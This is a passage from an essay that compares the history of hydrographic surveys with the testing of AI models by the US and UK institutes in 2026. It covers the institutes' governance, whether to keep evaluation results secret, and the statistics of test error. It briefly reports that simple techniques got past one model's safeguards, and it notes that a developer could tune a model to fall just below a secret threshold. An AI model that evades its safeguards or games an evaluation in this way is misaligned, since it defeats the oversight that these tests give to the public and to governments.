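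The Navy had a reasonable claim. Its officers had long commanded survey ships, and two offices charting the same sea would duplicate some work. Hilary Herbert, a congressman from Alabama who sat on the commission, wanted to give the offshore work to the Hydrographic Office and cut both surveys sharply. He also proposed taking the weather service away from the Army, so he had no general preference for the military. He believed elected representatives should directly control how scientific agencies used public money.

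John Wesley Powell, who directed the Geological Survey, and other government scientists defended the agencies, testifying that their work was entirely practical. Several also said that laymen could not judge whether research was legitimate, so political functionaries should not administer it. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked for advice, favoured bringing the scientific agencies together in a department of science. This would have settled the dispute by putting the agencies under people who understood the work.

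Hassler had made much the same argument about expertise. According to another chapter of the NOAA Central Library's history, he wrote that the survey's value lay in its quality, and that judging that quality took as much mathematics and physics as doing the work. He was right about triangulation, but outsiders can judge a good deal of what an agency does, and if they are not allowed to, the agency can waste money for years before anyone finds out. Ward could not have checked Hassler's triangles, but he could read a set of accounts, and he changed his mind after reading them.

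The majority of the commission preferred to leave the agencies where they were, and Congress agreed, so Herbert lost on that question. *Congressmen and scientists in the making of science policy* (Guston, 1994) finds that the commission nevertheless had more influence than historians had thought, because several of its recommendations became law through the appropriations process, where opponents in Congress overlooked them. The most important means of control was the itemised appropriation, in which Congress votes a separate sum for each named purpose instead of one sum for the whole agency. Congress also kept control over promotions and over how the agencies were organised. In Guston's view, Herbert was defending the duty of Congress to scrutinise the money it voted, and was not a crude enemy of science.

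This was a sensible division of labour, whether or not anybody designed it. Under an itemised budget, legislators can decide how much to spend on offshore soundings and ask what they got for it, without needing an opinion on how deep the water is.

### Why a naval office worked in Britain

Britain's hydrographic office succeeded under the Admiralty, contrary to Hassler's claim that every country's experience was against military direction. The office's least productive years came under a civilian, Dalrymple, and it began ordering surveys only under a naval officer, Hurd.

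Unlike the US Navy in 1818, the Admiralty had a permanent office and, in time, officers who made their careers in surveying. It also had a pressing reason to want good charts, because an admiral who accepted a bad survey might lose a ship.

Two countries are a small sample, and the Royal Navy was much larger than the American one, so nobody can say how much each of these advantages contributed. But the two histories are easy to reconcile if military control mattered less than two other conditions: the people in charge of the measuring had to be competent and free to choose their methods, and the department above them had to want accurate results. The US Navy met neither condition in 1818. By 1834 it had inherited a competent staff and did not interfere with their work. The Admiralty met the second condition from the beginning, but met the first only once it had surveyors at sea.

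For AI testing, a government can meet the first condition by hiring well and protecting the people it hires. The second is harder to meet. No president had a preference about where the South Shoal lay, but a government that has promised to promote its AI industry, or is in a quarrel with one of the companies, may well prefer one test result to another.

### The American testing centre in 2026

The US centre had three heads within about four months of 2026. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he took over. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article arguing for a stronger centre, says people attributed the removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026)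 reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. He was still doing both jobs in November.

The centre still had expertise. Transformer describes its technical staff as widely thought to be among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI. But they had little say in what the government did. In mid-2026 the administration imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The centre was only peripherally involved, though it appears to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. The Commerce Department formally made the decision on Mythos and Fable, but by Transformer's account the outcome depended on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet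 members and business leaders.

Unlike Hassler, who lost his staff and his post in 1818, the centre kept most of its ability to measure, but nobody was obliged to consider its findings. A hydrographic office rarely has this problem because its main readers are navigators, who act on a report of a new rock without waiting for a cabinet decision. The centre had few such readers left after June, when the administration stopped it from publishing its model assessments.

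In October the administration tried to bring the centre closer to decision-makers. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

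Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that somebody might alter or tone down its findings to suit the industry. The Coast Survey's history partly supports the move. Hassler kept his survey from being run by a committee because he had a friend in the cabinet, Livingston, and he stayed on in 1834 because of a personal promise from the president. But Livingston's protection ended when he left office, and within a year the survey was in a new department that Hassler hadn't asked for. The critics' fear has no real parallel in that history, since Livingston had nothing to gain from a false depth reading. The White House decides whether to restrict particular companies' models, and the centre's results can make those decisions look wise or foolish, so reporting to the officials who make them puts the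 centre's staff under a pressure that Hassler never faced.

### Britain's institute

UK AISI has much more influence, although it has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer calls it the British government's main office for overseeing advanced AI and says it contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, had been a chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. UK AISI also has several times the money and more than three times the staff.

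Developers' published reports offer some evidence of this difference. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found, and none that the American centre found. The reports may understate the American work, because developers may have security reasons to leave out the centre's findings.

Britain's institute has found faults in the most important commercial models, even though the government set it up in the science and technology department, which also wants the country's AI industry to grow. This weakens the popular argument that the American centre should move because the Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth and will be a poor home for safety testing. But Britain has less at stake, because the companies whose models it tests are mostly American. A damaging result about a British company that ministers were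 proud of would be a better test of the institute's independence.

### A new law or a new department

No federal law requires the centre to do its work. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would change that, the AI Security and Innovation Act, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte of California. The bill would write the centre into law, rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorise a modest budget for it through 2032. By mid-September, none of the AI bills that committees approved over the summer, including this one, had reached the House floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

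Transformer argues that such a law would help insulate the centre from political influence and stop a hostile administration from easily abolishing it. That is probably right, but the Coast Survey's history shows the limits of this protection. Congress authorised the Survey by statute in 1807, then took away its staff in 1818 with another statute, passed without debate. A law would protect the centre from a president acting alone, but it would do much less against a Congress that had lost patience, or a president who kept the centre and ignored it, as happened over Mythos.

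The details of the bill therefore matter as much as its passage. It caps the number of "critical technical experts" the centre may hire. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear. A cap is much milder than the ban of 1818, but it also restricts the hiring of experts, and the Coast Survey's experience suggests it could do more harm than leaving the centre in the wrong department. A fixed term for the director would also be worth adding, because four days is too short a time to run a laboratory, though the hydrographic record doesn't directly test whether fixed terms help.

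The bill also orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST, either to another part of the Commerce Department or into its own agency within the department. A broader draft by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would make such a move and have the centre license the private organisations that audit AI models. The centre would then do part of the regulator's job as well as the surveyor's, two jobs that the maritime countries mostly keep separate. If an auditor it had licensed missed a danger, the centre would have some reason not to look for that danger itself.

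Some members of Congress have discussed other departments, namely Energy, State and War (the administration's name for the Defense Department). The Department of Energy has national security expertise and an agreement with AI companies on supercomputing. The War Department most resembles the Admiralty because it uses AI models and could lose people if one fails, so it would have good reason to want accurate tests, at least of the models it buys. But it would also have more reason than Commerce to keep the results to itself, and merchant ships could not use the Admiralty's charts until Hurd opened them to public sale.

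## Deciding what to publish and what to keep secret

For about its first 25 years, Britain's hydrographic office made charts only for the Royal Navy. Morris describes how Hurd had them packed in boxes, one set for each station where warships served. A merchant captain bound for the same waters had to buy a privately published chart, even if naval officers had surveyed the route.

### Why governments hid charts and then sold them

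Trading companies hid charts to protect their profits. The Dutch East India Company made its chart-makers swear secrecy and its captains hand back their charts after a voyage, because a rival who knew the way to the spice islands could buy the same cargo. Navies worried that an enemy would use a chart to bring ships and troops close to shore. Morris's account of the Crimean War of 1853–56 shows that the worry was reasonable. A small British survey ship in the Baltic sounded the approaches to the Russian fortress at Bomarsund and then led the fleet in. Another surveyed the Black Sea port of Balaklava so that the army besieging Sevastopol could land its supplies.

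Secrecy also harmed the country that practised it. Its merchant ships could be wrecked on rocks that its navy had found. If only naval captains used a chart, they would miss some errors that merchant captains might have noticed. And a government that shared its charts with nobody had little to offer in exchange for foreign charts, which the Admiralty was still struggling to get in the 1820s.

Hurd tackled this last problem by trading. In 1819 he agreed to exchange charts with Denmark, only five years after Britain and Denmark had stopped fighting. In 1821 the Admiralty approved the sale of its charts to the public, although the first sales don't appear in the accounts until after Hurd's death in 1823.

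Peace probably made both decisions easier. When the wars with France ended in 1815, the navy had ships and officers to spare, and Hurd used them to start surveying the world. By his death, eleven vessels were at work, from the Canadian lakes to Australia. An enemy was now less likely to use the results, and British merchants were sailing to most of the places surveyed.

Hurd's successor, William Parry, issued the first catalogues, so that buyers could find out which charts existed. Under Francis Beaufort, who ran the office from 1829 to 1855, the catalogue grew to nearly 2,000 charts. But Beaufort insisted on examining every chart himself before publication and often sent charts back for correction. Morris says that a mass of material was still awaiting his approval when he retired, and criticises him for taking no account of urgency. For captains, a survey awaiting approval was as useless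 as a secret one. Beaufort partly made up for the delays by printing corrections to existing charts, from 1832 in the *Nautical Magazine* and later as separate Notices to Mariners.

### Wartime compromises

The US Coast Survey still kept some of its work secret after it opened its charts to the public. In 1861, at the start of the American Civil War, it prepared "Notes on the Coast", confidential descriptions of the southern shore for the Union ships that were to blockade it. Although the survey could not recall the charts it had sold before the war, it could keep its new advice from the Confederates.

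Britain's office had a harder task in the First World War, when it had to tell Allied ships about minefields and wrecks without helping German ships to move freely. It issued several series of Notices to Mariners, each with its own level of classification. It also kept the shipping authorities fully informed and let them pass on whatever a particular ship needed to know. Navies still combine public and secret information by adding restricted layers of military data to the electronic charts that merchant ships use.

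These compromises mostly withheld information that would help an enemy. Minefields are the clearest example, because whoever lays one wants enemy ships to hit the mines. In peacetime, hardly anybody gains when a ship hits a rock, so a hydrographic office can assume that nearly everyone who reads about the rock wants to avoid it. The case for open charts depends on that assumption, which holds for only some kinds of information about AI.

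### The American dispute of 2026

By June 2026 the American testing centre, then still called CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models. Judging by NIST's list of its output, it had published reports on only a few, so most of its results were confidential before anyone told it to stop publishing.

On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process" for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and related tasks. The process would set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA, the military agency that intercepts foreign communications,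 would decide which models had crossed it. NIST, the centre's parent agency, only had to be consulted.

The same officials were to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could ask whether a model still in development counted as covered. If so, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. These partners would use their early access to make critical infrastructure more secure. The order rules out requiring a licence to release a model.

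It is vaguer about who may see the results. It provides for sharing assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", and assigns "such a determination" to the NSA's director. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, takes this to mean deciding which models are covered. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, took it to include deciding whether to share the assessments. Under either reading, the public has no right to see the results.

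A week after the order, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had also restricted CAISI's work. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, quotes the instruction to "stop issuing public reports of its model assessments". She considers this censorship and objects that CAISI is a civilian body with a public mission.

On 26 June, Senator Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios, the two White House officials responsible. He supported the NSA's role in protecting infrastructure but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help later researchers, and that CAISI had done a service by publicly exposing security weaknesses in Chinese models.

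The halt turned out to be partial. NIST's list shows these publications after June:

| Date in 2026 | What the centre published |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model |
| July | Joint assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model |
| 17 September | Assessment of the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2 |
| Autumn | Guide to preparing for incidents while training and evaluating models |
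| 24 November | Draft guide to uplift studies, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

CAISI (2026) also produced its July report quickly, completing its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release and publishing it nine days later. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its safeguards allowed it to help users develop cyberattacks.

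All three models assessed are Chinese, but the reports also include some information about American models, which CAISI used for comparison. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 had cyber capabilities on a par with those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, and that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did.

In a letter of 13 August to the Commerce Secretary, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, complained of a narrower omission. The letter, released by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026), cited reports that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Trump's AI Action Plan had told the centre to study this and, "as appropriate", publish the results. Security can hardly explain the omission, because anybody can download one of these models and ask it about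 Taiwan. Khanna also asked why the administration had blocked the centre's assessment reports, but most of his letter concerned propaganda and the lack of a permanent director.

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). In September a coalition from the left and right called on the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that large companies had read the framework but that open-source developers were largely left out. CBS News (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

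The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The government promptly handed over 132 pages, nearly all blacked out, as the AI critic Gary Marcus showed in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but by early November The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration had declined to produce key documents despite the agreement. There was no sign by early December that it had released the framework.

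### Questions, dangerous details and results

A testing body can keep secret its test questions, the details that would help somebody do harm, or its results. The reasons for each are different, so a good reason for hiding the questions may not justify hiding the results.

NIST's AI Technology Evaluation keeps its test data secret. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them in an isolated environment on data the models have not seen, according to *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) by the American National Standards Institute, a private body. The first three tasks all test how well models analyse images. If NIST published the images and the correct answers, developers could train on them, deliberately or by accident.

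Hydrography offers no precedent for keeping test questions secret, because a rock's charted position remains accurate after it is published. School examinations are a better precedent. Secrecy does prevent outsiders from checking whether NIST's questions are fair or its answers correct, whereas anyone with a boat and an echo-sounder can check a charted depth. NIST could reduce this problem by publishing its method and some sample questions, then releasing the full set after retiring it.

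Dangerous details include a working program for breaking into a computer and the exact wording that gets a model past its safeguards. They resemble the positions of wartime minefields, since some readers would use them to cause harm. But a tester can usually leave them out and still report the finding. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. A hospital deciding whether to use the model needs that figure but not the techniques. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, which is a reason to want a government's figure as well.

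Some details become harmless with time. Once a software maker has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, there is much less reason to hide how the flaw worked. The executive order sets up a clearinghouse, run with companies, to find such flaws and coordinate fixes.

### The case for secret results

Hiding results is harder to justify, but there are serious arguments for it. Some readers of an AI evaluation want to use the dangerous capabilities it describes. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable" model with open weights, which warns banks of a threat but could also help criminals choose a model. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, describes the order as treating AI both as a strategic asset and as an emerging means of attack. A government that thinks of a model as a weapon will be reluctant to publish how well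 it performs.

Published results can also reveal what is in a secret test. Hickok opposes the order's secrecy, but she accepts that classifying the benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can and can't detect. Someone with access to several of the tested models could run their own attacks on each and compare the outcomes with the published scores. With enough detailed scores, they might infer what the test covers. Such a leak would matter more for the NSA than for NIST, since the NSA may know of software flaws that nobody else has found.

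Delay can give defenders a head start. When Anthropic developed Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, it at first gave access only to selected defenders. According to Fasano and colleagues, they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had a comparable model. If a government discovers such an ability before the developer does, publishing at once could deprive defenders of that head start.

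The strongest argument for secrecy is that American developers let the government test their models voluntarily. The order promises them confidentiality and protection for their trade secrets. A company that expected a damaging public report could refuse to take part, and the government would then learn nothing about its unreleased models. Charting offers little guidance here, since surveyors don't need consent from anyone whose reputation a chart could damage.

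### How long a result needs to stay secret

Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos Preview. It announced what the model could do at the same time, but did not make the model or the unrepaired flaws public. The announcement probably helped, because it gave software makers a reason to hurry.

Such a head start is also short. Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was comparably good at building attacks only five months after that announcement. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on its cyber tests. Its earlier internal tests, on open-weight models released between January and September 2025, had put the gap at 6 to 10 months. A delay of a few months is easier to defend than hiding an American model's result for years, which protects very little if a freely available model will soon have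 the same ability.

UK AISI's study is itself an example of delayed publication, since it made the earlier internal estimate public alongside the new one.

The American centre's reports since June have been on open-weight models, and the fear of guiding attackers doesn't explain that choice. An attacker can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, so a report on its abilities helps him more than a report on a model that a company can monitor and withdraw. The centre could reasonably argue that nobody can recall an open-weight model, so its users need a public warning, whereas an American company can repair its own model after a private warning. That would justify keeping a report secret until the company has made the repair, but not afterwards.

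Publishing detailed scores carries most of the risk of giving away the test. Broad statements, such as that one model's cyber abilities are similar to another's, reveal much less, and the centre already makes them.

Companies might still refuse to give a government access to their models if it publishes what it finds. The government could reduce this risk by agreeing with developers, before testing, that it will publish a summary once a model is on sale, after giving the company time to correct errors and remove dangerous details. Some companies might still refuse. But OpenAI and Anthropic have continued to work with UK AISI while disclosing, in their own public reports, vulnerabilities it found, which suggests that they can tolerate some disclosure.

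Even when a result must stay secret, the people who can act on it need to know about it. Hickok points out that many cybersecurity staff at companies running critical infrastructure will not see the classified results. Britain's wartime office handled this problem by briefing the shipping authorities, who passed the essentials to ships. An American equivalent could tell a power company which defences to strengthen without revealing how the NSA had tested the model.

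Secret results also need outside review. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the work, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers' money. Government officials would still make the final decision. This review would take time, but it would restore some of the checking that users do on a public chart.

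Most of the arguments for hiding results don't apply to the unpublished framework, because it is a set of rules. The one good reason to keep part of it secret is that a developer that knew the exact threshold could adjust a model to score just below it. But developers can already ask the government whether a model is covered, so those who take part can learn roughly where the threshold lies, while those left out learn nothing. The White House could withhold the threshold and the test questions and still publish who may take part, how it chooses trusted partners, and how a developer can challenge a decision.

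## Measuring to a stated quality

An office that publishes its results also has to tell readers how large the errors might be. Hydrographers began formal discussions of how to do this in 1957, and the IHO issued its first standard for survey accuracy in 1968. The current edition, *Standards for Hydrographic Surveys* (2024), usually called S-44, limits the error in each depth and how much of the seabed a surveyor may leave unexamined.

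### From lead line to multibeam sonar

For centuries surveyors measured depth with a lead line, a marked rope with a weight on the end. Each cast gave the depth at a single point, and if the boat drifted, the rope slanted and the measured depth was too great. The surveyor also had to work out where the boat was, usually from angles to landmarks on shore.

Echo-sounders largely replaced the lead line in the twentieth century. An echo-sounder sends a pulse of sound downwards and times the echo:

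depth = speed of sound × time ÷ 2

Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 m per second, so the echo from a bottom 20 m down returns in about 27 thousandths of a second. Early echo sounders had one beam and measured only a narrow strip under the ship. A multibeam sonar sends a fan of beams to both sides, so neighbouring passes can overlap and leave no gaps.

Some of the errors in a sounding are the same at every depth. If the surveyor has the height of the tide wrong by 10 cm, every sounding is wrong by 10 cm. Other errors grow with depth. If the surveyor's figure for the speed of sound is 1% too high, a depth of 20 m comes out 20 cm too deep and a depth of 100 m comes out a metre too deep. S-44 therefore sets its limit with two terms:

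largest allowed error = √(a² + (b × depth)²)

Here a is the part of the error, in metres, that stays the same at all depths, and b is the rate at which the rest grows with depth. Taking the square root of the summed squares gives a smaller total than adding the errors directly, because two independent errors are unlikely to both be at their worst in the same direction. The true depth must lie within the limit with 95% confidence, which for normally distributed errors means 1.96 standard deviations.

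For Order 1a surveys, which suit many coastal waters, a is 0.5 m and b is 0.013. At a depth of 20 m, the limit is √(0.5² + 0.26²), or about 0.56 m. If a survey only just meets the standard, a charted 20.0 m means the true depth is probably between 19.4 m and 20.6 m, and about one sounding in twenty will have a larger error.

S-44 has five orders, from the strictest to the loosest:

| Order | Where IHO recommends it | Error allowed at 20 m | Search for objects | Size of object the survey must find |
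|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Shallow harbours and channels with minimal room under the keel | 0.21 m | 200% of the area | Cubes over 0.5 m |
| Special | Places where room under the keel is critical | 0.29 m | 100% | Cubes over 1 m |
| 1a | Places where objects on the bottom may matter but room under the keel is not critical | 0.56 m | 100% | Cubes over 2 m |
| 1b | Places where room under the keel is not an issue | 0.56 m | Optional | None specified |
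| 2 | Water deeper than 200 m | 1.10 m | Optional | None specified |

A 200% search covers everything twice. The Order 2 figure is only for comparison, since that order normally starts at a depth of 200 m, where the limit is 4.7 m. An error that large could wreck a ship in a harbour, but it makes no difference to one with 200 m of water beneath it.

Orders 1a and 1b allow the same error in each depth, but a 1a survey must search the whole bottom for objects, while a 1b survey may measure as little as 5% of it. Accuracy and coverage are therefore separate qualities of a survey.

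Surveyors calculate before they start whether their equipment can meet the required survey order, and check again afterwards using the data they collected. The authority responsible for the survey, not the surveyor, decides whether it met the standard. Even then, S-44 warns that no single system is guaranteed to find every object.

### The grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2

On the evening of 7 August 1992 the British liner Queen Elizabeth 2 left Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts, with 1,824 passengers and 1,003 crew. The ship was running late, so the master and the pilot agreed to increase speed to about 25 knots. At 21:58 it shook heavily twice as it hit two rocks south of Cuttyhunk Island that were not on any of its charts.

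Nobody was hurt. Repairs cost about $13.2 million and lost revenue came to an estimated $50 million, according to the *Safety Recommendation* (1993) that US accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent to the ship's owner, Cunard.

The shallowest charted depth near the rocks was 39 feet (11.9 m). It came from a 1939 survey, which had replaced an 1887 lead-line survey that recorded deeper water. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report of the Investigation into the Grounding of Passenger Vessel Queen Elizabeth*, the 1939 survey ship ran lines 400 m apart, using an echo-sounder that covered a circle about 0.4 times as wide as the water was deep. At 39 feet, the strip was less than 5 m wide, so the survey measured little more than 1% of the bottom, while the least strict of today's survey orders requires 5%.

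The 1939 soundings were accurate to an estimated 1 foot (0.3 m), within the 0.52 m that Order 1a would now allow at that depth. When NOAA resurveyed the area after the accident, it measured 39 feet at the place where the chart showed 39 feet. But the rocks, at depths of 34.2 and 33.4 feet, lay between the 1939 survey lines.

The master had also misjudged the tide and the ship's sinkage. A ship moving fast through shallow water sinks lower, an effect that sailors call squat. The master expected at least 8 feet of water under the keel, but the investigators' figures for the second rock leave none:

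| | Master's estimate | Marine Accident Investigation Branch's findings |
|---|---|---|
| Least depth on the chart, or over the second rock | 40 ft | 33.4 ft |
| Height of tide | 2 ft | 0.8 ft |
| Ship's draught at rest | 32 ft | 32.3 ft at the bow |
| Sinkage at speed | 1 to 1.5 ft | at least 2.7 ft at the bow |
| Water left under the keel | 8 to 9 ft | none |

At rest, the ship would have cleared both rocks by almost 2 feet. The British investigators estimated that it sank around 3 feet lower when under way, and the NTSB estimated 4.5 to 8 feet, both more than the master had allowed for.

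The investigators disagreed about how much the charts were to blame. The British report concludes that the charts' appearance misled the master. Their soundings were frequent and evenly spaced, which made the survey look thorough, and the charts did not give its date. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1993) to NOAA agrees that American charts lacked the information a mariner needs to judge a survey, but adds that these charts were good enough to plan a course clear of the 39-foot sounding. According to the Nautical Institute's *Grounding of the QE2*, the NTSB found that the probable cause was that those on the bridge failed to discuss and agree on a plan, and to keep track of the ship's situation after an unplanned change of course.

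Hydrographers argued about the grounding again seventeen years later. Hydro International's *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2* (2009), a trade magazine article, blamed the surveyors of 1939 for finding a shoal and not investigating it properly. The reply, Hydro International's *Grounding of the Queen Elizabeth 2 (response)* (2009), asked readers to consider the circumstances the surveyors had worked in, and pointed out that prudent mariners leave a safety margin.

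A mariner can't choose a sensible margin of water under the keel without knowing how good the survey is. Five feet may be enough over a bottom that a modern sonar has searched completely, but reckless over one that a surveyor sampled at 400-metre intervals before the Second World War. In their recommendations, the British investigators asked the UK Hydrographic Office to show the dates and extent of foreign surveys on its charts, and the NTSB asked NOAA to add survey dates, methods, line spacing and accuracy.

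### Zones of confidence

Electronic charts now carry this kind of information as zones of confidence. The hydrographic office assigns each area of the chart to one of six categories, which the navigator can display over the depths.

| Category | Allowed depth error | At 20 m | Did the survey search the whole seabed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.5 m + 1% of depth | 0.7 m | Yes |
| A2 | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.4 m | Yes |
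| B | 1 m + 2% of depth | 1.4 m | No |
| C | 2 m + 5% of depth | 3.0 m | No |
| D | Worse than C | | No |
| U | Not yet assessed | | Unknown |

Surveyors use the survey orders as standards for new work, while navigators use the zones to judge how far to trust the office's existing data, including very old surveys. The 1939 survey could not have rated higher than B, however accurate its soundings, because it left most of the bottom unsearched. A navigator who saw that category would know that there might be an undetected rock between the soundings.

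### How far wrong is a test score?

Suppose that an AI model completes 400 of 500 test tasks, a score of 80%. If the tasks are an independent random sample of some larger set, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 500) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take four times as many tasks. And if the 500 tasks are really 100 problems in five versions each, and a model that solves one version nearly always solves the rest, the margin is closer to 8 points.

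This margin makes sense only if the testers have decided what they are measuring. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain, because another set of questions might have been easier or harder. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy, as NIST's *New Report* points out. The usual way of calculating the margin works for generalised accuracy but gives too wide a range for benchmark accuracy.

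Keller and colleagues also try a statistical model that estimates how able each AI model is and how difficult each question is. In its simplest form,

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a right answer. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher it is 73%. The method needs more assumptions than a plain average but often gives a narrower margin. They applied it to 22 leading language models on three well-known benchmarks. On one of these, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that the question-writers had assigned turned out to be a poor guide to which questions the models found difficult.

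The method can also separate two kinds of inconsistency. A group of models averaged about 83% on both a task about tables of penguins and a task about spotting invalid logic. On the penguin task, the models tended to repeat their result on any one question, and the failures were concentrated in certain questions. On the logic task, they were more likely to get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. These are different risks for someone who must rely on a single answer, and the average doesn't show the difference. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton told NIST that research on the reliability of AI agents bears directly on its draft guidance for running benchmarks.

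An average also can't reveal what the questions don't cover. A test might establish quite precisely that a model answers 30% of dangerous chemistry questions and still miss the one recipe it can give perfectly, just as the 1939 survey got its soundings right but missed the rocks. Failing to find an ability is also weaker evidence of its absence than it looks. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 3% (roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, at 95% confidence). At that rate, a criminal who can run the model a thousand times would expect 30 successes.

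S-44 also calls for caution about negative findings. Before an office removes a doubtful rock from a chart, the standard recommends searching the area within a radius of at least three times the uncertainty in the rock's reported position. AI testing has no agreed equivalent, such as a minimum number of attempts or amount of computing required before a tester may report that a model cannot do something.

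### Set-ups, leaked questions and human studies

A score also depends on the set-up. Testers choose how to word the instructions, how many attempts to allow, and whether the model can search the web or run programs. A model that fails to break into a computer when given only a text prompt may succeed when given hacking tools and a day to use them. A score reported without its set-up is therefore incomplete, just as a figure for the clearance under the Queen Elizabeth 2 would be without the ship's speed, since the clearance depended on speed as well as depth.

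A leaked test mostly pushes a score up, whereas the errors described so far could push it either way. Suppose a model can solve 75% of a certain kind of problem, but 100 of the 500 test questions appeared in its training data and it has memorised the answers. It will score 100% on those and about 75% on the other 400, or 80% overall. With the margin of 3.5 points, the range is 76.5% to 83.5%, which excludes the true figure of 75%. Adding more questions from the same leaked source would narrow the margin but would not make the score more accurate.

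This is a systematic error, which repeated measurement does not average out. S-44 combines systematic and random errors into one total, and Hydro International's *S-44 and the systematic error* defends this for navigation because either kind of error can run a ship aground. The article argues that the combined figure suits dredging less well, because dredging contractors measure volumes over large areas, where a small constant error in depth adds up. AI test results are more like dredging, because people use them to rank models, and a leak that helps one model more than another can change the ranking however many questions the test has. Testers should therefore report what they did about leaks separately from the margin of error.

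Uplift studies have a further problem because they need human volunteers. Suppose 40 of 100 people complete a laboratory planning task with a model and 25 of 100 complete it without one. The uplift is 15 points, but the margin is about 13, so the real effect could be anywhere from a trivial 2 points to a very large 28. With 50 people in each group and the same success rates, the margin rises to 18 points and the study can't rule out that the model made no difference. Recruiting several hundred suitable people is slow and expensive, and the developer may have released a better model by the time the study ends. NIST's guide to these studies, SP 2400-801, is still a draft, so American testers don't yet have a settled official method.

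NIST's other work is at a similar stage. In its report on ARIA, a pilot programme for evaluating AI, NIST says that ways to capture measurement uncertainty and carry it through to the final result are still in development. NIST also keeps a public catalogue of measurement methods, but warns that listing a method does not validate it. AI testers therefore have some good statistical advice but no equivalent of a survey order, a single label from which a reader can learn the quality of the work behind a result.

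### A possible grade for AI results

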